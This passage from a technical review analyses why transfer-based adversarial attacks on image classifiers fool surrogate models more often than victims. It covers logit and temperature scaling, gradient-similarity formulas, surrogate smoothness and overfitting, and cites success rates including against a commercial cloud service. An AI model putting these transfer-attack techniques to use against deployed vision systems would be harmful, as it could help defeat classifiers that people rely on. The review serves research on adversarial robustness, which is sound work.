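The share is one half for the ordinary loss and two thirds for $K = 2$, whatever the value of $T$. The temperature instead changes how the remaining weight is divided among the wrong classes. (The overall size of the gradient doesn't matter to attacks that keep only its sign.)

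Suppose the first of five classes is the true one and the logits are [2, 1, 0, −1, −2], which Yang and colleagues also use as an example. The table gives the true class's probability after scaling and the split of the weights, as percentages.

| K | T | True-class probability | Weight on lowering the true class | Weights on raising the four wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 32.2, 11.8, 4.4, 1.6 |
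| 2 | 1 | 92.8 | 66.7 | 21.5, 7.9, 2.9, 1.1 |
| 1 | 8 | 25.3 | 50.0 | 14.9, 13.2, 11.6, 10.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 30.3 | 66.7 | 10.0, 8.8, 7.8, 6.8 |

The ordinary loss puts almost a third of the weight on raising the second class, which is already the closest competitor. At $T = 8$, the attack raises all four wrong classes almost equally.

### How much of the gap the remedy removes

Yang and colleagues tested the remedy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. They report that it raised the average success rate against ordinary victims by up to 12.69 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 11.9 on CIFAR-100 and 4.14 on ImageNet. Against eight defences on ImageNet, the largest gain was 6.11 points.

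The ImageNet figure excludes the feature importance-aware attack (FIA), which disrupts features in a middle layer instead of maximizing a loss at the output. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, FIA gained 9.5 points. The table compares the largest gains with the gap. Success rates are in percent, and each cell gives the value without and then with the remedy.

| Data set, attack and surrogate | Surrogate success | Victim success | Gap in points |
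|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SINI-FGSM, VGG16 | 93.5 → 98.4 | 71.8 → 84.5 | 21.7 → 13.9 |
| ImageNet, SINI-FGSM, ResNet-152 | 99.9 → 100 | 60.3 → 64.5 | 39.6 → 35.5 |
| ImageNet, SGM, ResNet-152 | 99.5 → 99.9 | 67.1 → 71.1 | 32.4 → 28.8 |
| ImageNet, FIA, ResNet-50 | 99.9 → 99.8 | 57.1 → 66.6 | 42.8 → 33.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the success rate on the victims rose by 12.69 points, and part of that gain came from examples that had previously failed even on the surrogate. The success rate on the surrogate also rose, so the gap shrank by only about 8 points. On ImageNet, the remedy removed about a tenth of the gap in the two cases with ordinary cross-entropy attacks, and a little over a fifth for FIA. If the fuzzy domain causes the gap, the remedy leaves most examples in that domain.

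Even these gains are probably larger than a real attacker would get. Yang and colleagues picked the best values of $K$ and $T$ from heat maps of the average success rate on the victims. An attacker with no access to the victims would have to use values that worked on other models.

The FIA result also fits poorly with the theory behind the remedy. FIA normally measures a feature's importance by how strongly it affects the true-class logit (the fuzziness). Yang and colleagues replaced that logit with their loss, and they attribute the improvement to the extra information about wrong classes. So their largest ImageNet gain came from no longer relying on the fuzziness alone.

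### Does the surrogate's logit predict the victim's errors?

The verbal definition of the fuzzy domain can't explain the gap, because it restates it. Yang and colleagues describe the domain in words as the region that only the surrogate misclassifies. The share of examples in that region is the gap, apart from the few examples that fool only the victim. This would be true whether the gap came from different gradients, overfitting or anything else.

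The formal definition avoids this circularity because it doesn't refer to the victim. But it then needs evidence that the two thresholds on the surrogate's logit separate the examples that fool the victim from those that don't. Yang and colleagues give no values for the thresholds. They plot only the average fuzziness over all images. As $K$ or $T$ rises, this average falls and the success rate against the victim mostly rises.

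A single pair of thresholds can't work for every victim. The SINI-FGSM examples built on VGG16 fooled VGG19 far more often than they fooled ResNet-152. Each example had the same surrogate logits in both tests, so whether it was inside the formal fuzzy domain didn't depend on the victim. The thresholds could vary by victim, but the attacker would then need to know something about the victim to use them.

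The two definitions also cover different images. An unperturbed photograph usually has a high true-class logit, so it belongs to the underfitting part, even though the surrogate classifies it correctly. And an attack can make the surrogate misclassify an image without lowering the true-class logit. If the logits change from [2, 1, 0, −1, −2] to [2, 3, −1, −2, −2], the fuzziness is still 2, but the predicted class changes from the first to the second.

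The theory has a deeper problem with temperature scaling. An example is in the overfitting part if its true-class logit is below $z^+$, so lowering the logit further can't move it out. Yet Yang and colleagues argue that a higher temperature avoids the overfitting part while reducing the fuzziness further, and their plots show the reduction. Their argument might work if "overfitting" meant moving in an unstable direction, but they don't define it that way.

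Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, provide a useful check. They proposed the relative cross-entropy (RCE) loss, which subtracts from the ordinary loss its average over all $C$ possible labels. The softmax terms cancel, leaving

$$L_{RCE} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} z_c - z_o$$

They found that the logits of trained networks sum to almost exactly zero. On ImageNet, the sum for ResNet-50 averaged 0.01, while the absolute values summed to about 1,830. Maximizing the RCE loss is therefore nearly the same as minimizing the fuzziness. They also showed that the RCE loss is the limit of the ordinary loss at high temperature, which Yang and colleagues later present as their Proposition 4.

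Zhang and colleagues measured the rank of the true class among the 1,000 ImageNet classes after an attack at 16/255. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the true class had an average rank of 753 under the ordinary loss and came last on every image under the RCE loss. Switching to the RCE loss also raised the success rate on all five victims, by between 0.4 and 2.5 points, whereas the rates should have dropped if pushing the true class down too far caused overfitting. With a DenseNet-121 surrogate, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

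With the RCE loss, I-FGSM pushed the true class further down the victims' rankings, from an average of 34 to 72 on DenseNet-121 and from 61 to 145 on ResNet-152. This supports the assumption that damage to the surrogate's predictions carries over to other models. But the victims' error rates hardly changed, probably because most of the extra drop in rank was on images that already fooled them.

The best evidence for the overfitting part comes from Yang and colleagues' own comparison with the RCE loss at 8/255. VMI-FGSM did worse with the RCE loss than with the ordinary loss on all three ImageNet surrogates, by 1.4 to 4.1 points, so lowering the logit as directly as possible can hurt. However, SINI-FGSM did better with the RCE loss on two of the same three surrogates, so the effect depends on the attack. Their tuned loss also beat the RCE loss in all 42 combinations of data set, surrogate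 and attack, but this is weaker evidence because high temperatures approximate the RCE loss and they chose the temperature by looking at the victims.

A direct test would keep the surrogate, attack and budget fixed, group the examples by fuzziness, and measure how often each group fools a given victim. The theory predicts that the success rate will peak at intermediate fuzziness. A success rate that only rises as the logit falls would be consistent with the underfitting part of the theory but contradict the overfitting part, and a flat rate would contradict both.

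### The orthogonality assumption

Proposition 3 is Yang and colleagues' argument that a higher temperature stabilizes the attack. It concerns the angle between the loss gradients at two images within the budget, which should be small if the attack is to keep moving in a steady direction. They assume that the input gradients of the different logits are at right angles to one another at every image, since each class has its own characteristics. From this they derive an upper bound on the angle, and show that the bound is smallest when $T$ goes to infinity:

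$$2 \arccos \frac{2\sqrt{C - 1}}{C} + \angle(\mu, \nu)$$

The vectors $\mu$ and $\nu$ weight all the logit gradients equally, one at each image, and the temperature doesn't affect the angle between them.

A smaller upper bound doesn't necessarily mean a smaller angle, and this bound is too loose to constrain the angle much. Its first term is 74° for five classes, 106° for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 173° for ImageNet's 1,000, and the angle between $\mu$ and $\nu$ is added to that. Two gradients can't be more than 180° apart. At $T = 1$ the corresponding term for ImageNet is at most 175°, so raising the temperature improves the bound by about two degrees.

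The assumption conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' observation that the logits sum to nearly zero. They found this on both clean and adversarial images, which suggests that the sum stays near zero as the image changes. If so, the gradients of all the logits must also add up to nearly zero. Gradients at right angles to each other can't do that unless each is nearly zero, because the squared length of their sum is the sum of their squared lengths.

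The violation of orthogonality matters even though it is tiny for each pair of gradients, because the proposition concerns a combination of all 1,000 gradients and small correlations add up. If 1,000 classes were completely interchangeable, each pair of gradients would have a cosine of only −0.001. Yet at infinite temperature the wrong-class gradients together equal the gradient that lowers the true-class logit, whereas under the orthogonality assumption they would point in a different direction.

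This changes what the two kinds of scaling do. In the five-class example, if the logits always sum to zero and the classes are interchangeable, the ordinary loss gives a direction, before taking signs, that is 23° away from the one that lowers the true-class logit fastest. Setting $K = 2$ reduces the angle to 13°, and setting $T = 8$ reduces it to 4°. So both adjustments lower the fuzziness more directly, and no separate mechanism guards against lowering it too much.

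### Other explanations of the same adjustment

Temperature scaling can help even without a fuzzy domain. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) also divides the logits by a temperature, but in targeted attacks. The margin is the target class's logit minus the logits of its competitors. With two classes, once the margin exceeds 6, the target class has a probability above 99% and the gradient of the ordinary loss almost vanishes. In the paper's tests on ResNet-50, the margin rose quickly and then levelled off, so further steps achieved little. Dividing the logits by $T$ lets the margin grow about $T$ times as large before it levels off.

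That could explain Yang and colleagues' targeted results, where success rates rose towards those of the RCE loss as the temperature increased. It doesn't explain their untargeted results, because the gradient of an untargeted attack doesn't vanish when the attack succeeds. As the true-class probability approaches zero, the gradient's weight on lowering the true-class logit approaches its maximum.

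Zhang and colleagues' explanation fits both cases better. At a low temperature, the attack mostly pushes the image towards the closest wrong class on the surrogate, while at a high temperature it pushes the image away from the true class without favouring any particular wrong class. The closest wrong class may be different on the victim, so a perturbation that doesn't depend on which one is closest on the surrogate could plausibly transfer better.

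In the same month, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) also published *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Direction Tuning*, which blames poor transfer on the length of the attack's steps and doesn't use the fuzzy domain. Long steps stray from the steepest direction, and short ones make the attack oscillate. When they gave MI-FGSM ten times as many iterations, its average success rate against victim models fell from 70.5% to 65.0% with a ResNet-50 surrogate, and from 39.9% to 27.1% with Inception-v3. The overfitting part seems to explain these drops, if the extra iterations lowered the true-class logit. But VMI-FGSM, which averages gradients over nearby images, improved from 84.5% to 89.5% with ResNet-50 and the same increase in iterations. An account based on a logit threshold would have to explain why more optimization hurts MI-FGSM and helps VMI-FGSM, which oscillation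 explains easily.

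## The view that the two models' gradients point in different directions

An attack on a surrogate moves the image in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss fastest. If the victim's loss rises fastest in some other direction, part of the perturbation doesn't help fool the victim, so the attacker needs a larger budget. On this view, the region that only the surrogate misclassifies exists because the two gradients point in different directions, and the angle between them determines its width.

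### From an angle to a gap

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for perturbations small enough that the loss is roughly linear. Let $g_s$ and $g_v$ be the input gradients of the surrogate and the victim at the unperturbed image. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the victim's loss by about

$$\Delta L_v \approx \delta \cdot g_v$$

Under an ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation for fooling the surrogate has length $\varepsilon$ and points along the surrogate's gradient, so $\delta = \varepsilon\, g_s / \|g_s\|_2$. Substituting this gives

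$$\Delta L_v \approx \varepsilon\, \frac{g_s \cdot g_v}{\|g_s\|_2} = \varepsilon \cos\theta\, \|g_v\|_2$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients and $\cos\theta$ is the gradient similarity. An attacker with the victim's parameters would move along $g_v$ instead and raise the loss by $\varepsilon \|g_v\|_2$. The transferred perturbation therefore achieves a fraction $\cos\theta$ of what a direct attack would. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out.

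Under an ℓ∞ budget, the perturbation is $\varepsilon$ times the signs of the surrogate's gradient, as in FGSM:

$$\Delta L_v \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i})\, g_{v,i} \;\le\; \varepsilon \sum_i |g_{v,i}|$$

The right-hand side is the gain from a direct attack. Let $w$ be the share of $\sum_i |g_{v,i}|$ that comes from colour values where the two models' slopes have the same sign. The transferred perturbation raises the victim's loss at those values and lowers it at the others, so it achieves a fraction $2w - 1$ of the direct gain. If $w$ is 57%, that fraction is 14%.

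Demontis and colleagues worked with two-class models and a loss that is positive exactly when the answer is wrong, so a large enough rise in the loss always changes the answer. Suppose the surrogate's answer changes once its loss has risen by a margin $m_s$, and the victim's once its loss has risen by $m_v$. The crossing budgets are then

$$r_s = \frac{m_s}{\|g_s\|_2} \qquad\qquad r_v = \frac{m_v}{\cos\theta\, \|g_v\|_2}$$

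If the two models have equal margins and equally long gradients, then $r_v = r_s / \cos\theta$, where $r_s$ and $r_v$ are the perturbation sizes needed to fool the surrogate and the victim, and $\theta$ is the angle between their gradients. If $\cos\theta$ is zero or negative, the perturbation doesn't fool the victim at any budget.

For example, suppose the surrogate's crossing budgets are spread evenly from 0 to 8 units and $\cos\theta$ is 0.25 for every image. The victim's crossing budgets are then spread evenly from 0 to 32 units. Success rates are in percent and the gap is in percentage points.

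| Budget | Surrogate success | Victim success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 8 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| 16 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 32 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The gap between how often the attack fools the surrogate and how often it fools the victim grows and then shrinks as the budget increases, even without any special region or flaw in the attack. The gap is largest at the smallest budget where the attack always fools the surrogate.

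In practice the cosine varies between images, and its average doesn't determine the gap at every budget. Suppose the cosine is 0.5 for half the images and 0 for the other half. The average is still 0.25, and the gaps at budgets of 4, 8 and 16 are the same as in the table. But at 32 the gap is still 50 points, and it stays at 50 for larger budgets, because half the perturbations are at right angles to the victim's gradient. Such a mixture could explain why victim success rates approach 100% so slowly.

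### Tests on small models

Demontis and colleagues took three measurable quantities from this analysis. One is the length of the victim's gradient, which limits how much any small perturbation can do. Another is $\cos\theta$. The third concerns the attack's own search, which may climb to a peak in the surrogate's loss that exists only because of the particular images in its training set. They measure this risk by the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point when they retrain it on different samples $D$ of the same kind of data:

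$$V(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_D\left[L_s(x, y)^2\right] - \mathbb{E}_D\left[L_s(x, y)\right]^2$$

They tested all three on telling handwritten 8s from 9s in MNIST. They trained victims on 5,900 digits and surrogates on 5,900 others, then attacked 1,000 test digits with ℓ2 budgets of up to 5, and repeated everything ten times. The models came from six learning algorithms, including support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks. With each algorithm, they trained a simpler and a more complex model, mostly by changing how strongly training penalized large weights.

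For every algorithm whose gradients could be measured, the simpler version had smaller input gradients and was harder to fool directly. The simpler versions also had less variable losses and made better surrogates, even when Demontis and colleagues trained them on only a fifth of the surrogate data. Pairs of models with more similar gradients had a higher ratio of transferred to direct errors at a budget of 1, as the formula predicts. The results were similar for Android malware classifiers.

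A simple surrogate also takes a larger perturbation to fool, so using one can narrow the gap both by raising the attack's success rate on the victim and by lowering it on the surrogate.

The formula doesn't apply to random forests, which have no input gradients, yet transferred examples fooled them on the digits at small budgets. Demontis and colleagues found one decision tree that checked whether a pixel was above 0.002. The attack had changed that pixel from 0 to 0.028, enough to flip the answer.

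These comparisons are correlations, and models with similar gradients may be alike in other ways. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an experiment that deliberately changed the angle. The researchers trained 16 pairs of LeNets, small convolutional networks, on MNIST, eight to have parallel gradients and eight to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) reports the same tendency for larger networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where transfer fell as training made the gradients less alike.

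This is good evidence that the angle affects transfer, though training for perpendicular gradients may change other properties of a network. If the gradients were exactly perpendicular and the loss were linear, there would be no transfer. The remaining 17% may have occurred because the gradients were not exactly perpendicular on the test images or because the loss curved.

### How similar real gradients are

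On ImageNet, the gradients of ordinary models are nearly perpendicular. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of each pair of five networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet). At a cosine of 0.02, the formula gives a crossing budget for the victim that is 50 times the surrogate's.

A cosine of 0.02 is small but probably not due to chance. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026, positive or negative, so 0.02 is about eight times the chance level. For CIFAR-10, *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports an average cosine of 0.141 between the gradients of a ResNet-18 and a VGG16. That is also about eight times the chance level, which is higher for CIFAR-10 because its images have only 3,072 colour values.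 By the formula, a cosine of 0.141 would make the victim's crossing budget about seven times the surrogate's, which fits the smaller gaps on CIFAR-10.

Even when the cosine between the two gradients is very small, a step along the surrogate's gradient can fool the victim far more often than random noise of the same size. The 2016 experiments measured perturbation size as the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), the ℓ2 norm divided by $\sqrt{N}$, on a scale of 0 to 255. At an RMSD of about 23.5, a single step along the surrogate's gradient fooled the other networks on 82% of images on average, while random noise caused errors on about 23%.

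If the formula holds, a transferred perturbation with an RMSD of 23.5 should do as much damage as a direct one with an RMSD of about 0.5. A cosine of 0.02 could therefore explain the 82% success rate if direct attacks at 0.5 also succeed on about 82% of images. The weakest direct attacks in these experiments were larger, with RMSDs of 1.2 to 1.6, and they fooled their own network every time but the others on only 8% of images. More generally, if the margins and gradient lengths are equal and the cosine is the same for all images, the victim success rate at a budget $\varepsilon$ should equal the surrogate success rate at $\varepsilon \cos\theta$. Attacks on the surrogate at budgets well below 1/255 would test this directly.

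The same reasoning predicts what happens when an attacker averages the gradients of several surrogates. If $k$ surrogates and the victim all have equally long gradients, and every pair has cosine $c$, then the averaged gradient has these cosines with the victim's gradient and with each surrogate's:

$$\cos\theta_v = c\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)c}} \qquad\qquad \cos\theta_s = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1)c}{k}}$$

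If any two models' gradients have a cosine similarity of $c = 0.02$, the average of four surrogates' gradient directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.04 with the victim's gradient and 0.51 with each surrogate's. Compared with a single surrogate's gradient, the averaged direction should therefore halve the perturbation budget needed to cross the victim's decision boundary and double the budget needed to cross that surrogate's.

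In the 2016 experiments, single-step examples built on four networks fooled the fifth on 79% of images at an RMSD of 17.2. Examples built on one surrogate had a slightly higher success rate at 23.5, so averaging reduced the budget by about a quarter instead of half. The four-network examples fooled their surrogates on 90% of images, compared with 97% for the single-surrogate examples at the larger RMSD, so the gap between surrogate and victim narrowed from 15 points to 11. The smaller budget and the narrower gap are both in the predicted direction.

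### Where the linear approximation fails

The formula uses gradients at the unperturbed image and assumes that they stay the same as the image moves. Demontis and colleagues expected this to hold for small perturbations, and for larger ones if the model is nearly linear. Adding the next term of the expansion shows that transfer attacks reach the limit sooner than direct ones:

$$\Delta L_v \approx \varepsilon \cos\theta\, \|g_v\|_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H_v\, \delta$$

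The Hessian $H_v$ describes how the victim's gradient changes as the image changes. If its largest absolute eigenvalue is $\sigma_v$, the second term can be as large as $\sigma_v \varepsilon^2 / 2$, so it can match the first term at a budget of $2\cos\theta\, \|g_v\|_2 / \sigma_v$. In a direct attack, $\cos\theta$ is 1. With a cosine of 0.02, the second term can therefore match the first at a fiftieth of the budget required in a direct attack. The formula becomes less reliable as the gradients become less similar.

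*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* illustrates this with a photograph of an anemone fish. The researchers plotted each network's answers on a plane defined by VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. Moving along the gradient soon changed the answers. Moving the opposite way also changed them much sooner than moving in the random direction did, even though it should have made VGG-16 more confident in the right answer. The researchers attribute this to the gradient changing dramatically as the perturbation grows.

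The five networks' boundaries on this plane were close together, as Tramèr and colleagues found for smaller models, even though the networks' gradients are nearly perpendicular on average. So the angle at the unperturbed image can make the victim look safer than it is at larger budgets. VGG-16 also had a small pocket of wrong answers inside the region it classified correctly, which the other networks lacked. An adversarial example in this pocket fools only VGG-16, and pushing it further in the same direction can restore the right answer. This is only one photograph, but such pockets can't occur under the linear account.

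Iterative attacks pose another problem because they recompute the surrogate's gradient at every step. After the first step, the angle between the two models' gradients at the original image no longer measures how well the attack's direction works against the victim.

### A lower bound that includes curvature

Zhang, Hu and colleagues add curvature to the analysis. They measure a model's smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, averaged over images, where a smaller value means a smoother model. They then derive a lower bound on the probability of transfer, meaning that both models classify the original image correctly and the perturbed one incorrectly. Their proof adapts an earlier bound and gives

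$$\Pr[\text{transfer}] \ge 1 - \alpha - \gamma_s - \gamma_v - \frac{\varepsilon(1 + \alpha) - (1 - \alpha)\left(c_s - \varepsilon\sqrt{2 - 2\kappa}\right)}{\varepsilon - c_v}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest allowed probability that the attack fails on the surrogate, $\gamma_s$ and $\gamma_v$ are the models' error rates on unperturbed images, and $\kappa$ is the lowest gradient similarity on any image. $\sqrt{2 - 2\kappa}$ is the distance between two unit vectors with cosine similarity $\kappa$.

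The other two terms depend on the margins and the curvature. For each image, let $m$ be the lowest loss of any wrong label on the perturbed image minus the loss of the right label on the original. Then

$$c_s = \min_{(x,y)} \frac{m_s - \sigma_s \varepsilon^2/2}{\|g_s\|_2} \qquad\qquad c_v = \max_{(x,y)} \frac{m_v + \sigma_v \varepsilon^2/2}{\|g_v\|_2}$$

where $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_v$ are now each model's highest curvature on any image. Roughly, $c_s$ is the surrogate's shortest distance to an error and $c_v$ is the victim's longest, with allowances for curvature that make the bound more cautious.

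To see when the bound says anything, suppose that the attack always fools the surrogate and that neither model makes mistakes on unperturbed images. Then $\alpha$, $\gamma_s$ and $\gamma_v$ are zero, and the bound becomes

$$\Pr[\text{transfer}] \ge \frac{c_s - c_v - \varepsilon\sqrt{2 - 2\kappa}}{\varepsilon - c_v}$$

The derivation requires $\varepsilon > c_v$, so the bound is positive only if $c_s - c_v > \varepsilon\sqrt{2 - 2\kappa}$. This condition fails even when the surrogate and the victim are the same model. The square root is then zero because $\kappa$ is 1, but $c_s$ is a minimum over images and $c_v$ is a maximum of quantities that are at least as large, so $c_s - c_v$ can't be positive. The lower bound on the probability of transfer is therefore zero or negative, even though transfer is certain.

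For different models, the condition is even harder to meet. The average similarity on CIFAR-10 was 0.141, and $\kappa$ is the minimum, so it can't be higher than that. If $\kappa$ is below 0.5, the square root is above 1. Since an attack that always fools the surrogate implies $c_s \le \varepsilon$, $c_v$ would have to be negative. On every image, the victim would then have to be more confident in some wrong label after the attack than it was in the right label before it. The bound would therefore guarantee transfer only if the attack had already fooled the victim by a wide margin.

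The bound is weak because it is based on the worst image and the worst perturbation of length $\varepsilon$. Zhang, Hu and colleagues use it mainly to decide what to measure. The bound improves when the two models' gradients are more similar and when the surrogate is smoother, and they test both relationships in experiments.

### Similarity matters most at small budgets

Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained surrogates in many different ways on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each victim and budget, they correlated the victim success rate with the surrogates' properties. The table gives the average correlation over four victims.

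| Data set and property | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, gradient similarity | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10, smoothness | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| ImageNette, gradient similarity | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| ImageNette, smoothness | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

As the budget shrinks, similarity matters more and smoothness less. Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain that a gradient has little room to change within a small budget, so transfer depends on whether the two models' gradients align at the start. At a larger budget, the gradients also have to stay aligned as the image changes, which is more likely if the models are smooth.

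The pattern is clearer on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNette. On ImageNette, the correlation with similarity hardly falls, and at 16/255 it is still well above the correlation with smoothness. Part of the fall on CIFAR-10 may be a ceiling effect, because at 16/255 examples from several kinds of surrogate fooled the victims almost every time, which left little variation for any property to explain.

Together, similarity and smoothness accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in victim success rates. Surrogate success rates barely predicted them, with correlations between −0.16 and 0.20. So an attack's success on the surrogate is a poor predictor of whether it will transfer, at least when the attack is already strong.

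These figures compare surrogates with one another, so they show which surrogate will do better against a given victim. They don't show that the angle between the gradients explains the whole gap in fooling rates between any one surrogate and the victim.

### Why slightly robust surrogates transfer better

Adversarial training with a small budget produces a better surrogate than ordinary training, but the advantage shrinks or disappears as the training budget grows. Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity. Adversarial training makes a model smoother, and most of that gain comes at small training budgets. It also makes the model's gradients less similar to an ordinary victim's, and the similarity keeps falling as the training budget grows.

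They also tried sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which trains a model so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. They combined SAM with a penalty on the input gradients of the logits. The table gives PGD's success rate on ImageNette, in percent, averaged over four victims.

| Training of the ResNet-50 surrogate | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11 | 27 | 59 |
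| Slight adversarial training | 17 | 58 | 97 |
| SAM | 20 | 52 | 86 |
| SAM with gradient penalty | 33 | 77 | 97 |

Slight adversarial training raised the success rate by 5 points at 4/255, 31 at 8/255 and 38 at 16/255, as one would expect if it works mainly by making the surrogate smoother. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, it clearly helped against only two of the four victims, and the success rate against DenseNet-121 fell from 70.7% to 65.3%. SAM increases gradient similarity more than slight adversarial training does. It raised the cosine between ResNet-18 and VGG16 from 0.141 to 0.196, and adding the gradient penalty raised it to 0.219. By the linear formula, SAM and the penalty together would reduce the victim's crossing budget from about seven times the surrogate's to between four and five times.

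The rise and fall also appeared on a commercial service. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues sent their ImageNette examples to Alibaba Cloud at 8/255, those from the ordinary surrogate succeeded 18.6% of the time. An adversarially trained surrogate with an ℓ2 training budget of 1 raised this to 35.0%, but one with a training budget of 5 lowered it to 15.6%. At 16/255 the rates were 52.2%, 82.6% and 60.0%, so the surrogate with a training budget of 5 did better than the ordinary one.

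Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes gradients less similar because it changes the distribution of images the model learns from, since perturbed images differ from natural ones in ways the victim's training never covered. To test this, they changed the training data in other ways. Similarity fell from 0.141 to 0.103 with Cutout, which blanks out part of each image. It fell to between 0.035 and 0.047 with three methods that change the labels: Mixup, which blends two images; CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another; and label smoothing, which assigns some probability to wrong labels.

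However, a mismatch in training data can't be the whole reason. Two models that both used label smoothing had a gradient similarity of only 0.022, and two that both used CutMix had 0.064. If the mismatch were the only cause, these pairs should have been about as similar as two ordinary models. Changing the labels seems to make gradients less alike even when both models are trained the same way.

Mixup also shows that the angle alone is not a reliable guide, because higher similarity can come with less transfer. Against a victim trained with Mixup, a surrogate trained the same way had a similarity of 0.160, compared with 0.038 for an ordinary surrogate. Yet the Mixup surrogate's examples fooled the victim only 54.4% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the ordinary surrogate's. The trade-off could explain this, since Mixup mostly made models less smooth on CIFAR-10.

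### Newer tests with robust models

Adversarially trained victims can differ from ordinary surrogates in both of the formula's factors. Their gradients are usually shorter, which protects them against any small perturbation, and may also point in different directions. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 attacks on ImageNet at 4/255. One of the strongest, LGV, builds its examples on a collection of related surrogates. Its success rate fell from 87.4% to 2.2% against a victim with an adversarial-training defence from 2020.

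An attacker can't lengthen the victim's gradients but can choose a surrogate whose gradients point in a more similar direction. On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that an adversarially trained VGG16 had a gradient similarity of 0.131 with an ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.178 with an adversarially trained one. In the ImageNet tests by Djilani and colleagues, robust surrogates raised the success rate against robust victims by an average of 6.5 percentage points. The effect can be much larger on CIFAR-10. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues attacked a VGG16 they had adversarially trained with a budget of 0.05, the attacks succeeded 22.5% of the time with an ordinary surrogate and 69.6% with one trained in the same way as the victim.

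A surrogate's robustness alone is a poor predictor of how well its examples transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under a strong direct attack and compared the ranking with how well examples built on them transferred. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack, and the researchers concluded that robustness was not a significant factor. This doesn't contradict the claim about slightly robust surrogates, because a benefit that rises and then falls as robustness increases can produce a correlation near zero, and models built as defences may all be past the peak.

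*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* proposes choosing the surrogate by comparing gradients directly. Its sensitivity maps reduce each slope to one of three values, with a threshold of 0.00001, and the researchers compared the maps on 100 correctly classified images. If the three values stand for up, down and negligible, comparing the maps is close to checking the sign agreement that the ℓ∞ formula requires, although it gives steep and shallow slopes equal weight. But an attacker who can't see the victim's gradients can't make this comparison and would have to guess from models of the same kind.

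## The view that the attack overfits the surrogate

The angle between two models' gradients at the original image only describes how an attack starts. An iterative attack then takes many more steps along the surrogate's gradient, and some researchers attribute the gap in success rates to this continued fitting to the surrogate. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) compares an attack to training, with the surrogate as the training data, the adversarial example as the parameters, and the victim as the test data. By this analogy, an adversarial example that fits the surrogate too closely should fail on the victim, just as a classifier that fits its training data too closely does worse on new data.

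The two problems look alike when written side by side:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) \qquad\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} L(\theta_j, x + \delta, y)$$

An attack fits one perturbation to $k$ surrogates, just as training fits one set of parameters to $n$ images. Most transfer attacks use a single surrogate, so for a standard ImageNet input they adjust 150,528 numbers to fit one data point. We would expect a classifier trained that way to overfit.

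Loosely, an attack overfits the surrogate if it fools the surrogate more often than the victim, which only restates the gap. In the stricter sense, it overfits if further optimization makes an example less effective against the victim while the example stays as effective, or becomes more effective, against the surrogate. The stricter claim can be tested, and it needs a mechanism to explain why this would happen.

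### Bumps in the surrogate's loss

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) propose an explanation for this overfitting. Two accurate models should have similar losses on a large scale, but each loss also has its own small bumps. A low bump can still be steep if it is narrow, so it can dominate the gradient at a point while giving the attacker little information about the loss over a wider region.

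When an attacker takes small steps on such a surface, each gradient combines the broad slope that the models share with the slope of the nearest bump. Following these gradients leads the image up the bump and keeps it near the top, which uses part of the budget to raise the surrogate's loss where the victim has no bump. A single long step can't settle on a peak this way, but its direction depends entirely on the gradient at the original image, including the slope of any bump there. A path of many steps crosses several bumps, whose slopes may partly cancel. The mechanism therefore doesn't predict whether one step or many should transfer better.

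To test the idea, Wu and colleagues replaced the surrogate's gradient $g$ with its average over noisy copies of the image:

$$G_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\left[g(x + \xi)\right]$$

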